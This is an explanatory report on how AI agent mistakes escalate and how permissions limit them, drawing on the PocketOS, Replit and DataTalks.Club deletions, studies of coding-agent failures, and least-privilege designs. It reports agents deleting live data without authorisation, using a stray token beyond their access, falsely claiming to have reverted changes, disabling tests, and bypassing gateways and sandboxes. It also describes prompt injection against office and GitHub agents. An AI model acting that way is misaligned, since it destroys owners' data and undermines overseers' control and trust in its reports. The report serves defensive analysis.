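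Self-replication widens a mistake's reach and makes delay more harmful, because each new copy can produce others. An AI agent could cause this by making one mistake in a script that copies files between machines and running it once. The script would then keep spreading on its own, even if the agent never copied itself or stayed focused on the task.

An error in a shared component can reach many systems at once. One CrowdStrike file went to many organisations that otherwise had little to do with each other. The Morris worm also relied on uniformity. About three-quarters of the computers on the internet ran some version of Unix, although the worm could infect only two makes of machine.

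Many copies of one model can also make the same mistake independently. Knight's staff produced a simple version of this when they put seven more servers in the same faulty state as the eighth. With AI agents, the trigger could be a misleading alert that every copy interprets the same way, as in the simulation of fifty purchasing agents.

Finally, one automatic response can trigger another. In 1979 and 1980, computer tests and worn-out chips in the United States produced false warnings of a Soviet missile attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* describes how American bomber and missile forces took alert measures in response, and Soviet leaders complained about the danger. If each side treats the other's precautions as preparation for an attack, a faulty chip could start a real crisis. Automatic responses can also stop an error from spreading, as the pauses in trading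 did in 2012.

Large errors can also disable the tools people need to stop them. The worm blocked the message explaining how to kill it. Knight's main monitoring program ran late and gave inaccurate figures when trading was heavy and staff needed it most. A recovery plan that works for a small error may therefore fail for a large one, even if the cause is the same.

An AI agent would need different access for each mechanism to turn its error into a catastrophe:

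| What enlarges the error | Access the agent would need |
|---|---|
| Machine speed | Direct control of something a whole society depends on, such as bank payments, with no cap on the number of actions |
| Self-replication | Permission to run programs on a networked machine, and a password or security flaw that opens many others |
| A shared component | The right to publish updates to software that most hospitals, banks or power companies use |
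| Many copies of one model | Modest access for each copy, if the copies together run most of an essential service |
| Automatic responses | The ability to send a signal that other systems act on, such as a warning of attack |

An update to a shared component is probably the most straightforward route to large-scale harm, because one valid credential and one tool call could be enough to send it out. The CrowdStrike accident suggests that wide reach alone would usually cause an outage that people can repair. A catastrophe would probably also require the update to destroy data along with its backups, or to disable essential services long enough that people die or go without necessities.

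An agent may need the least access to cause large-scale harm when its output triggers automatic responses. An agent that only writes reports for a warning centre controls no weapons, but its mistake could still cause enormous harm if commanders or other machines act on the report before anyone checks it. Anyone estimating an agent's blast radius should therefore include the systems that react to its output, which a list of its permissions won't show.

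### Are AI errors becoming more random?

These accidents show that a program can do widespread harm without a goal, but they don't show whether future AI failures will be of this kind. Hägele and colleagues tried to answer that question in the Hot Mess study. Their main measure, "error-incoherence", is the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias. It runs from 0, when the model makes the same error every time, to 1, when its errors are completely inconsistent.

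Suppose an agent is supposed to pay a $100 invoice. If it pays $110 on every attempt, its average squared error is 100. All of that error is bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. If it pays $90 on half its attempts and $110 on the other half, its average squared error is still 100, but its average payment is correct. All of the error is then variance, so its error-incoherence is 1.

The study tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real software bugs to fix, and questions about a model's attitudes to topics such as its own survival. The researchers generally collected at least 30 attempts at each task. For the software bugs, they recorded which automatic tests each attempted fix passed.

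In every setting, error-incoherence rose with the length of the task. Longer tasks also tend to be harder, so the researchers compared attempts at the *same* task. Attempts longer than the median for that task had clearly higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, although their accuracy was similar. This is the study's strongest result because difficulty can't explain it.

Making a model think for less time wouldn't necessarily make it more consistent. With a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. One possible explanation is that unusually long reasoning is often a sign that something has already gone wrong.

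The results on model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy general-knowledge questions, but on the hardest questions it stayed level or rose with size, a trend the researchers describe as noisy. They also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Hägele and colleagues conclude only that scale alone seems unlikely to eliminate inconsistent errors.

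Averaging reduced inconsistency more predictably. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias stayed the same.

An agent can compare several proposals before it acts, though it can't average actions it has already taken. It could draft a deletion command three times and run it only if all three drafts match, which would catch many random errors. But a long task requires many such decisions, each of which depends on the last, so the extra drafting adds up. The drafts may also match because they all contain the same mistake.

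### Does the study support the conclusion about accidents?

Critics argue that the measure doesn't capture incoherence in the ordinary sense, and so can't show that future failures will look like accidents. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all its error is variance, so it counts as highly incoherent, but it makes hardly any errors and could be very good at pursuing a harmful goal.

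A commenter on that post adds that variation can be part of a good strategy. A skilled poker player bluffs unpredictably on purpose, and an AI system that did something similar could look incoherent by this measure while competently pursuing a goal.

The study's method of scoring software repairs shows the problem clearly. If an attempt passes a given test with probability p, its average error on that test is 1 − p. The bias part is (1 − p)² and the variance part is p(1 − p). Dividing the variance by the total error leaves p, so error-incoherence on a single test equals the pass rate. If "the database still exists" were a test and an agent deleted the database once in 100 attempts, its error-incoherence on that test would be 0.99, whether the agent had become confused or had deliberately waited until nobody was watching.

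Any rare failure will therefore look almost entirely random on this measure. This seriously limits its use in research on catastrophes, because the failures that matter most are likely to be rare. The measure can show that an agent doesn't fail in the same way every time, but not why it failed when it did.

The finding about long tasks seems sound, even though the broader conclusion is doubtful. Another, weaker objection in the comments is that this finding is trivial, because models make more mistakes on harder tasks. But harder tasks could just as easily produce the *same* mistake every time, and comparing attempts at the same task controls for difficulty.

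The critics point out that larger Gemma 3 models had lower error-incoherence on four of five groups of questions. They also reject the study's theoretical argument that AI systems are unlikely to act as consistent optimisers because only a vanishingly small share of all possible systems do. Only a vanishingly small share of possible systems write grammatical English, yet developers have trained models to do that very well. Developers are also working hard to make agents pursue long tasks reliably.

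Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, warns that a model's answers could stay consistent and pass routine checks while gradually becoming less accurate, because the world or the model has changed. She calls this "epistemic drift" and argues that governance based on consistency would miss it. Kinne founded a company with a method for detecting such drift, so she has an interest in the problem being important, but her point is reasonable. It is more about slow deterioration than single mistakes, though a drifting model could also make one very harmful error.

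In their revised paper, Hägele and colleagues use the narrower term "error-incoherence" but keep the prediction about industrial accidents. They also warn that bias could dominate if developers train a capable model on a badly chosen goal. The models they studied date from summer 2025, so the results are weak evidence about today's much more capable agents and even weaker evidence about superhuman ones.

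The distinction between independent and linked errors is useful for estimating blast radius. Suppose that 1,000 copies of a model receive the same alert and each has a 1% chance of responding disastrously. If their errors are independent, about ten copies will fail, and almost never more than 30. If their errors are perfectly linked, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 fail together. Both cases average ten failures, but only linked errors carry a realistic risk of losing everything the copies control.

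If AI errors become more random, large groups of agents may be somewhat safer than they would be with consistent errors. This would not help when agents share a component, because one agent's random mistake there can affect everyone who uses it. Hägele and colleagues also cite research suggesting that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, so operators can't assume that different models will fail independently.

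## What have AI agents destroyed by mistake, and what was recovered?

AI agents have deleted live databases, weeks of programming work and, reportedly, a finished season of television. In the best-documented cases, the loss was smaller than it first looked because someone had a copy the agent couldn't reach. The most fully documented case is a deletion at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms.

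### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, software that rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. Some of these firms can't operate without the software. The agent was Cursor, an AI code editor, running Claude Opus 4.6, which had been Anthropic's flagship model until earlier that month. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the accident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

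The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to solve the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage at the company's cloud provider, Railway.

Deleting a volume this way requires an API token, a digital key that lets a program send commands to Railway. The agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it could also delete storage. The agent sent the token and the volume's ID in a single request, and Railway's server deleted the volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. The volume held live data, not test data.

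The deletion also erased the backups that Crane could see. He wrote that Railway kept them on the same volume as the data, and that Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The newest copy he still had was three months old.

The next morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect their cars, and the staff had no record of them. Crane loaded the old copy and spent Saturday helping rental firms reconstruct three months of bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. PocketOS's newest customers had no account in the old copy, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected that mismatch alone to take weeks to clear up.

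Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. Railway blamed much of the delay on a support engineer who thought a colleague was already handling the request, according to Chandler's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (2026). The request progressed once Crane reached Cooper directly. On 27 April Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

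### How much of the data came back?

The customer probably got all of its data back. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer is running again "with all their data", and Tom's Hardware describes the recovery as apparently complete. Railway has an interest in reporting a full recovery, but Crane, who had publicly attacked the company two days earlier, also confirmed the recovery.

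Several reports give a worse outcome, mainly because they rely on Crane's first post, which he wrote before the recovery. In the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss" in a summary that the OECD labels as AI-generated. The 30 hours seem to come from Crane's post, where he gave that as the time he had waited for an answer about recovery. By then his customers were already working from the old copy. Chandler wrote on 4 May that the company had to fall back on a three-month-old backup, though the same article quoted Railway's statement that it had restored the data.

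Crane places the deletion on a Friday afternoon, the day after a Railway announcement of 23 April. Live Science also gives 24 April in *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The OECD's entry is dated 27 April, when the story was spreading.

The data was recovered because Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" in case of hardware failure or the loss of a data centre. Abdelwahab says it does this even for customers who haven't set up backups. He also explains Crane's missing backups differently, saying the agent's request triggered a chain of deletions that made them *look* unavailable on the customer's screen. Either way, Crane couldn't restore them himself.

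The deletion was reversible all along by the definition used here. Railway had the means and the right to restore the database, but nobody dealing with Crane knew this for most of a weekend. In the loss formula, the share restored (q) was close to 1, and almost all of the loss came from c, the harm people suffered while they waited. A support engineer's misunderstanding increased c more than anything the agent did after its first nine seconds.

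Other customers may not get the same recovery. In a support thread about a different accident, *PostgreSQL Service Crashed and Recent Data Is Missing After Restart*, Railway told a customer in an automated reply that it had no internal snapshots of the customer's database unless backups had been turned on beforehand. This seems to conflict with Abdelwahab's account, though the reply came from a bot and concerned very recent data, which an older off-site copy might not include.

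### What Railway changed

Railway already had a safeguard against this kind of accident, but it didn't cover automated requests. In August 2025 the company announced, in *Restore Deleted Volumes* (2025), that volumes deleted from the dashboard, the website where customers manage their systems, would stay recoverable for 48 hours. For the next eight months, volumes deleted through Railway's API, the route for automated requests, including those from agents, were still erased immediately and permanently.

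Within days, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API, according to its *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now also delays deleting the backups and will redesign the page where customers create tokens.

That redesign responds to a dispute over who was to blame for the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token was effectively a master key. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed and that this one had the broadest scope available, though he conceded that the page made the right choice hard to see. Both were partly right. According to Railway's *Public API* documentation, a customer who picks "No workspace" when creating a token gets one that can do anything the customer can do, everywhere. The narrower tokens are limited by where they work, such as one project or environment. But Crane wanted a token limited to one kind of operation,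 so that a key for web domains could never delete storage.

### The agent's "confession"

Crane's post became famous mostly for the agent's reply when he asked why it had deleted the volume. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane treats this as an admission on the record.

The agent's apology is weak evidence about what went wrong. A language model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible explanation, and Live Science points out that AI agents can write whatever appeases the user. The rule the agent quoted is also narrower than the apology implies. It forbids destructive *git* commands (git is a program that tracks versions of code), and the request to Railway wasn't a git command. The agent may have violated the intent of its instructions without breaking that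 rule.

The record of the agent's actions is more useful than its apology. No one has identified a purpose for the deletion, so it fits the description of an incoherent failure. But the step before it was purposeful. The agent lacked the access it needed, so it searched for another key and found one. An estimate of its blast radius based on the keys PocketOS had deliberately given it would have been far too low, because the agent could also use any key left in a file it could read.

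Al Hasan and Biswas, in a study discussed below, describe a similar case. A user asked an agent to find out why part of a program was returning an authorisation error. The agent searched the developer's computer for credentials, took secrets from a configuration file and put them into a command, which exposed them in external logs.

### Similar errors with different losses

In July 2025 an agent from Replit, a company that lets people build software by describing it, deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) reports that the user had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes. The user, investor Jason Lemkin, said the agent told him a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and it worked.

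Chandler recounts a similar accident at DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, was building a new website with Anthropic's Claude Code agent on infrastructure that the course platform also used. The agent mistakenly created duplicate resources, then deleted the platform's live database while trying to remove them. AWS restored the database within 24 hours, after Grigorev paid for faster support.

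In October 2026 an AI agent with access to a Swedish TV production's server reportedly wiped the finished edit of a whole season, weeks before release, though the AI's role is still disputed. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* puts the loss at months of work.

| Case | The error | What the agent could reach | Was there a copy beyond its reach? | Final loss |
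|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Deleted a live volume to fix a credential problem in a test system | Everything the token's owner could control at Railway | Yes, Railway's off-site backup | A weekend of disruption and weeks of tidying up; the data came back |
| Replit, July 2025 | Deleted a live database during a code freeze | The live database | Yes, an earlier version that a rollback could restore | Disruption; the user said the rollback worked |
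| DataTalks.Club, reported March 2026 | Deleted a live database while removing duplicates | The live infrastructure of the course platform | Yes, AWS was able to restore it | Up to a day without the database |
| Swedish television season, October 2026 (AI's role disputed) | Reportedly wiped the finished edit | The production server | Apparently not | Reportedly months of editing |

The first three errors were about equally bad when they happened. Each agent had destroyed the live version of something its owner depended on, and each owner had reason to think it might be gone for good. But in all three cases, unlike with the television season, there was a copy that the agent couldn't delete.

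At PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, the owner couldn't restore the data without the provider, so recovery depended on the provider's procedures and how quickly the owner could get someone's attention. That is a poor recovery plan, and Grigorev seems to have reached the same conclusion. His later changes, none of which involved the agent itself, were to put backups in more places, test daily that he could restore them, and turn on deletion protection.

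The Replit case shows that an agent that deletes data may also be wrong about whether the data can be recovered. If it wrongly says recovery is impossible, the owner might stop trying.

These cases are consistent with the claim that a catastrophe needs both irreversibility and unbounded effects, but they are a weak test of it because all four belong in the column of the earlier table where a limit stops the effects. Each agent could reach only one organisation's data, and the harm went little further than that organisation and the people who relied on it. The cases do support the argument about restoration, since the same kind of mistake led to very different losses depending on whether a copy survived.

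PocketOS also shows that an agent can affect whatever depends on the system it damages. The token gave no access to the rental firms' own systems, but their staff at the counter had no list of bookings on Saturday morning.

### 547 complaints about coding agents

Individual stories get attention because they are dramatic, so they can't show what agents' mistakes are usually like. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) studied mistakes more systematically in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*. They collected 16,586 issues, which are public problem reports, from 13 repositories for AI coding tools and models on GitHub, a site where many developers store and discuss code. Three language models voted on which issues described a safety failure, leaving 789. People then read those and confirmed 547.

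To count, a failure had to occur in ordinary use, with no attacker involved. The researchers gave each incident as many labels as it needed, so the categories overlap:

- In 221 incidents (40%), the agent broke an explicit instruction.
- In 134 (24%), it carried out a destructive operation, such as permanently deleting data, code or system files without authorisation.
- In 100 (18%), it got around an access control or permission limit.
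- In 170 (31%), the user lost data. This is a label for the consequence rather than for what the agent did, so it can also cover files that an agent corrupted or overwrote.

The researchers also graded every incident for severity. Their scale takes account of both the damage and the effort of repairing it:

| Level | Meaning | Example from the study | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, critical | Immediate, irreversible harm | Deleting 3,000 lines of working code | 150 |
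| 4, high | Severe harm that people can repair with a lot of manual work | Inventing a history of code changes to hide errors | 176 |
| 3, medium | Damage that happens silently | Disabling security checks so that failing tests no longer fail | 221 for levels 1 to 3 together |
| 2, low | Code that is harder to maintain | Rewriting code for no good reason | |
| 1, negligible | Trivial matters of style | | |

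About 60% of the incidents (326) reached the top two levels, and 27% reached the highest, level 5. "Irreversible" covers a wide range of harm here. One of the study's examples of level 5 is a cloud bill. An agent set up a database costing $375 a month to hold 35 megabytes of data, and the developer found out six months later from a bill of $2,400. The money is gone, but the loss wasn't immediate, and it was much less serious than losing a company's only customer records.

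The developer could have cancelled the database in the first month for a loss of $375. The bill grew because nobody noticed the mistake, so its size depended almost entirely on t, the time until something stops the damage.

Agents that misreport their own work can delay recovery. The researchers labelled 86 incidents "deception", meaning that the agent made an unsupported claim about what it had done, and 53 "fabrication", where it also produced false evidence. Both labels describe what the agent wrote, and the researchers make no claim about its intentions. In one incident, a developer told an agent to add new code without changing any existing files. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. When the developer objected, the agent falsely reported that it had reverted the change. A developer who trusts such a report may not use a good backup until it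 is too late.

The worst single project loss the study describes happened during an eight-hour session, when the agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code and added 555 lines that didn't work. The user said this compromised 23 days of work. The study doesn't record whether an earlier version survived, so we can't tell whether the loss was permanent. The 150 critical incidents are probably best read as cases where the user reported a loss that looked permanent. For example, the PocketOS incident would have counted as critical on the Saturday but might not have by the Monday.

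More than 65% of the incidents happened while agents were fixing bugs or setting up and configuring systems, but fixing bugs is also one of the things people most often ask coding agents to do. Al Hasan and Biswas argue at one point that letting an agent change things makes a serious failure much more likely. This is plausible, since an agent that can only read files can't delete them, but they later acknowledge that the numbers can't show it.

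A small follow-up traced nine of 15 incidents to the model, for example to bad reasoning, and six to the software around it. Fifteen incidents are too few to give a reliable split, and public reports seldom include a full record of what the agent did. Still, the result suggests that a better model alone wouldn't prevent a fair share of these accidents.

Most of the reports date from the second half of 2025, so the agents involved were much weaker than today's.

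### Real harm and demonstrations

The Agent Incident Registry covers a wider range of events. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press, for AI agent incidents that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. They found 602 candidates and merged the duplicates, which left 487 records.

Their most useful decision was to separate *realised harm*, where a person or organisation suffered a consequence, from *demonstrated capability*, where somebody only showed that harm was possible. News coverage often calls both "incidents". The Replit deletion counts as realised harm. In June 2025, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak a user's data. That counts as demonstrated capability, because nobody documented a customer whose data had leaked.

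| How the event became known | Records | Realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| An attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| A failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| A security flaw that somebody reported responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| A research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| **Total** | **487** | **184** |

Well over half of the registry therefore consists of things that could have gone wrong but, as far as anyone knows, didn't. The second row is the relevant one for accidents, but it also includes self-driving vehicles and other machines that don't run on generative AI. If we count only generative systems that took the harmful action themselves, the registry contains 38 failures with no attacker, 34 of which did real harm.

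The gap between those 34 and the 547 complaints on GitHub comes from the rules for inclusion. A developer can file an issue in two minutes, while the registry requires a public disclosure with a supporting quotation and combines several reports of one event into a single record. Other counts use different rules. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found 698 cases between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI system took covert, deceptive or unrequested actions, according to Chandler. The security vendor Cyera has counted 188 cases, but it sells data protection, so it benefits if the problem looks large. Kumar and colleagues disclose that they have a similar conflict of interest because their employer sells security products for agents.

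Autonomy may well affect how often AI systems cause harm, but the registry's records can't show how much. Among generative systems that acted, 54% of the records for fully autonomous agents involve realised harm, compared with 8% for simple assistants. But most of the records about assistants come from security researchers who found flaws before anyone exploited them, while more of the records about autonomous agents come from actual accidents and attacks. When every group in the full registry was given the same mix of record types, the shares were 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous systems.

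The registry also lacks the data to test the claim about irreversibility directly. Kumar and colleagues wanted to record whether each harm could be undone and how much authority the agent had, but too few public sources gave that information for them to analyse it. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't establish how any safeguard performed. Anyone who writes up an agent accident could help by stating whether the agent could reach the backups and what people eventually restored.

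The collection is more immediately useful to people who test agents, because it includes failures that some security tests miss. InjecAgent, a well-known set of 1,054 security tests, covers only cases where an attacker plants instructions for the agent to follow. Nobody attacked PocketOS, so an agent could pass all of those tests and still delete the database.

### Why these counts give no error rate

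About 3% of the issues (547 of 16,586) described a safety failure. This is not the agents' error rate, because the issues are problem reports and feature requests, not tasks. Calculating an error rate requires the number of tasks that agents attempted, including those that went fine, and none of these collections includes that number.

The 134 destructive operations found on GitHub don't show how often agents do something destructive, because the total number of tasks is missing. The rate would be about one in 7,500 if agents ran a million tasks, and about one in 7.5 million if they ran a billion.

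The count of failures is unreliable too. Many users restore a file without telling anyone, and companies have good reasons not to disclose that a database was deleted. People are also more likely to report a spectacular failure than an ordinary one, which makes the typical mistake look worse than it is. Al Hasan and Biswas designed their filter to avoid false alarms, even though this meant missing some real failures. The monthly number of labelled failures in their data roughly doubled between June and July 2025 and stayed high, but this could mean that agents got worse, that more people used them, or that more people learned where to complain.

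The collections show that these failures happen in ordinary use, that some cause permanent losses, and that agents sometimes misreport the failures. That is enough to justify keeping a backup where the agent can't delete it, whatever the true failure rate is.

None of the accidents described here was close to a catastrophe. In the worst of them, a single firm, production or developer lost something valuable. This is only mildly reassuring. The 547 incidents aren't a random sample of agents' failures, and even a random sample of that size could rule out only catastrophe rates above about one in 180 failures, which would itself be an intolerable rate. At that rate, there would still be about a 5% chance of finding no catastrophes in the sample.

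The better explanation for the absence of catastrophes is that these agents worked on one company's database or one developer's project. An agent with access to something a whole society depends on could make the same mistake the PocketOS agent made.

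## How far do limited permissions cap the damage?

Limited permissions can cap the damage from a mistake even if nobody knows why the model made it, because a call outside the agent's access fails. But the cap holds only if the operator knows everything the agent can reach, and it doesn't prevent mistakes in actions the agent is allowed to take.

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, that every program and user should have only the privileges their job requires. They also argued that a system should refuse access unless someone has granted it. Coding agents often reverse this default, according to *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), because a newly installed agent inherits its user's access to files, credentials and the network.

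### One deletion and five checks

Suppose an online shop has an agent that deletes customer accounts on request. The shop keeps 2 million accounts in its live database and moves the 60,000 accounts due for deletion to a separate closure database. An employee asks the agent to delete one account, but the agent misreads the request and tries to delete every account. Five checks could stop the deletion or limit the damage.

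*Identity.* A gateway, a program between the agent and its tools, determines whose authority the agent is using. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that requires a secret-key signature on every user message. Each signature works once and expires after five minutes, and every tool call must refer to the latest signed message. A document claiming that the owner approved a deletion therefore gives the agent no extra authority. Here a real employee made the request, so the call passes.

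The database checks which actions the agent's token allows and where it allows them. If the token allows deletion only in the closure database, a call to wipe the main database fails, but the same call aimed at the closure database goes through.

The gateway compares each call with a list of permitted tools and details, such as file paths, web addresses or recipients. The shop could let the agent delete only one numbered account per call, so that "delete all" fails, but the agent could still delete the accounts one by one.

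In a sandbox, the operating system restricts the files, programs and network connections available to everything the agent runs, including scripts it writes itself. If the sandbox allows connections only to the gateway, it blocks any script that tries to contact the database directly.

The gateway counts deletions and refuses any more once the agent reaches a limit, such as 100 accounts an hour. Similar caps can limit spending or the number of records an agent may read.

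| Check | What it limits | Where it operates | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Whose authority the agent can use | The gateway | A real request that the agent misread |
| Token | Kinds of action, and the systems they can affect | The service that holds the data | A wrong deletion in the right database |
| List of allowed calls | Tools, destinations and other details | The gateway | A permitted call with the wrong account number |
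| Sandbox | Files, programs and connections | The operating system of the agent's machine | Harmful calls through a permitted connection |
| Caps | The number or value of actions in a period | The gateway or the service | A few wrong deletions, or many over a long time |

Suppose that, without a cap, the agent can delete 10,000 accounts a minute. These are the most accounts it could delete before somebody notices:

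| Set-up | Noticed after two hours | Noticed after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Token for both databases, no cap | 1,200,000 | 2,060,000 |
| Token for the closure database, no cap | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Token for both databases, cap of 100 an hour | 200 | 72,000 |
| Token for the closure database, cap of 100 an hour | 200 | 60,000 |

The cap only slows the damage, so it helps most when somebody notices quickly. The narrower token limits the total damage even if nobody notices, and it exposes only accounts the shop was going to delete anyway.

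A cap has to count the accounts affected rather than the calls made, because a single call can delete a whole database. When each agent has its own cap, the total damage allowed grows with the number of agents, as with the fifty purchasing agents, and a similar problem arises when agents create sub-agents. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proves that a sub-agent's worst case never exceeds its parent's if the sub-agent gets no more access than its parent and draws on the same remaining budget.

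Operators can also limit how long an agent keeps its access. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes that an agent hold a few permissions permanently and borrow others, with read access lasting up to 60 minutes and write access up to 20. Borrowing uses up a budget, and more powerful permissions and repeated requests use up more of it. In the paper's example, an agent fixing a faulty program reads the code first and then borrows write access for six minutes. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody yet knows whether the budget would influence how real models behave.

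### Limits that exist only in the prompt

Operators often write limits into the prompt as well, such as "delete only temporary files". The model usually follows these limits, but nothing outside the model stops a tool call that breaks them.

Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attack scenarios based on real agent incidents. The fully tested models refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks, and the most expensive model refused only half. With the gateway in place, no attack succeeded against any model.

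Agents also exceed their instructions when nobody is attacking them. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an action as overeager if nobody authorised it and it either changes something or reads a sensitive file. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and a file with the only copy of some live passwords. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files.

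The researchers wrote 500 such scenarios and ran them about 7,500 times in total on four coding agents (Claude Code, OpenHands, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI) with six models. They switched off the agents' permission gates, so the results show what agents try to do when nothing stops them. They then used fixed rules to check each run's commands and file changes for overeager actions.

To measure the effect of a written limit, the researchers used a separate set of 76 scenarios. Each had two versions, identical except that one prompt stated what the agent was allowed to do. When they removed that statement, the share of Claude Code runs with an overeager action rose for all three models they tried:

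| Model in Claude Code | With the statement | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |

A written limit can help considerably, but it doesn't prevent every violation. Sonnet 4.6 still overstepped in three of 76 runs with the limit in place.

The effect is probably much smaller on a wider range of prompts. In the 500 scenarios, where the researchers also varied four other features, the gap for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6, which chance could easily explain. Results on the small set were also unstable. When the test of MiniMax-M2.7 with no statement was repeated, the rate was 6.6% instead of 21.1%.

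The software around the model made a larger difference. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, took overeager actions in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. For the three agents that continue without asking, the range was 5.4% to 27.7%. Sonnet 4.6's rate was 1.1% in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code. OpenHands also completed about as many tasks as the others, although this comparison excludes its runs that timed out.

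This doesn't show that asking prevents every kind of mistake. In a repeat of the experiment with fewer models, OpenHands overstepped in 20% of clean-up runs and Claude Code in 8%, though this comparison used only 25 scenarios. The rules also raised some false alarms. They flagged 25 runs in a sample of 50, and people agreed with 19 of those flags.

A follow-up study, *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), reversed the ranking. It ran 10,000 benign tasks on the same four agents with five models and found overeager actions in 19.51% of them. The rate ranged from 4.8% to 57.2% across combinations of agent and model. OpenHands was now the worst of the four agents, averaging 36%.

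One likely reason is that SNARE also flagged any run in which the agent added or removed a file, even if the user would have accepted the change. It also favoured scenarios that had already caused trouble, and added pressure such as a demo in five minutes. One of its added phrases invites the agent to clean up anything else, which comes close to giving permission. The researchers say the 19.51% figure measures how often their method can provoke overeager actions, not how often they occur in ordinary use.

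Written limits failed here too. In one data-migration scenario, SNARE flagged all 14 combinations of agent and model that ran it, even though the text explicitly refused permission. The researchers attribute 56% of the variation they could explain to the agent software, 21% to the model, and the rest to particular pairings of the two. Both studies suggest that the software matters more than the model, but their results differ on which software is safer. The models tested are several months old, and newer ones may overstep more or less often.

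### What scoping misses

An agent may find credentials that nobody meant to give it, as happened at PocketOS. In another SNARE task, Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenHands all opened a settings file and copied live passwords into their output. One remedy is to keep secrets off the agent's machine. In Kodathala's system, the agent refers to a secret by name, and the gateway supplies the secret itself only after approving the call.

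General-purpose tools also weaken permission limits. A shell runs any command the agent types, so permission to use one can let the agent do nearly everything the user can. Many operators ban dangerous commands, but there are many ways to write a deletion. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a test of 1,709 lists of banned commands from GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were vulnerable, depending on the type of workaround.

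An agent can also use its shell to bypass the gateway. When Kodathala left the built-in tools of two agent programs switched on, the model carried out the sensitive action through those tools and never contacted the gateway. A sandbox would still restrict the agent if it held, but Rashidi also reports a test in which capable models found and exploited known weaknesses that researchers had deliberately left in sandboxes. This risk matters more for an agent with a wrong goal than for accidents.

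Permissions that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. If an agent can read private files, read messages from strangers and publish online, a stranger can send it instructions to leak the files. Parkinson and colleagues describe a similar attack on an agent connected to GitHub, in which a malicious instruction in a public project led the agent to publish its user's private code. A common type of token gives such an agent about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, in every project the user can access. Summarising one project's problem reports takes only two read-only tools.

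One proposed system refuses any request that would complete a dangerous combination of permissions. It keeps refusing until the operator discards the agent's context, because the agent may still have what it read from private files even after giving up access to them. This protects against attacks and also against accidents, such as an agent publishing the wrong file. But the combination may be spread across several agents, as *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) warns, so checking each agent separately isn't enough.

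Some jobs also require dangerous access. An agent that deletes customer accounts needs permission to do so, and no token can show whether it has picked the right customer. Of the 39 papers that Rashidi reviewed, none of those on access control dealt with overeager actions. Kodathala's system likewise isn't designed to stop an owner's agent from taking destructive actions that the owner is entitled to take.

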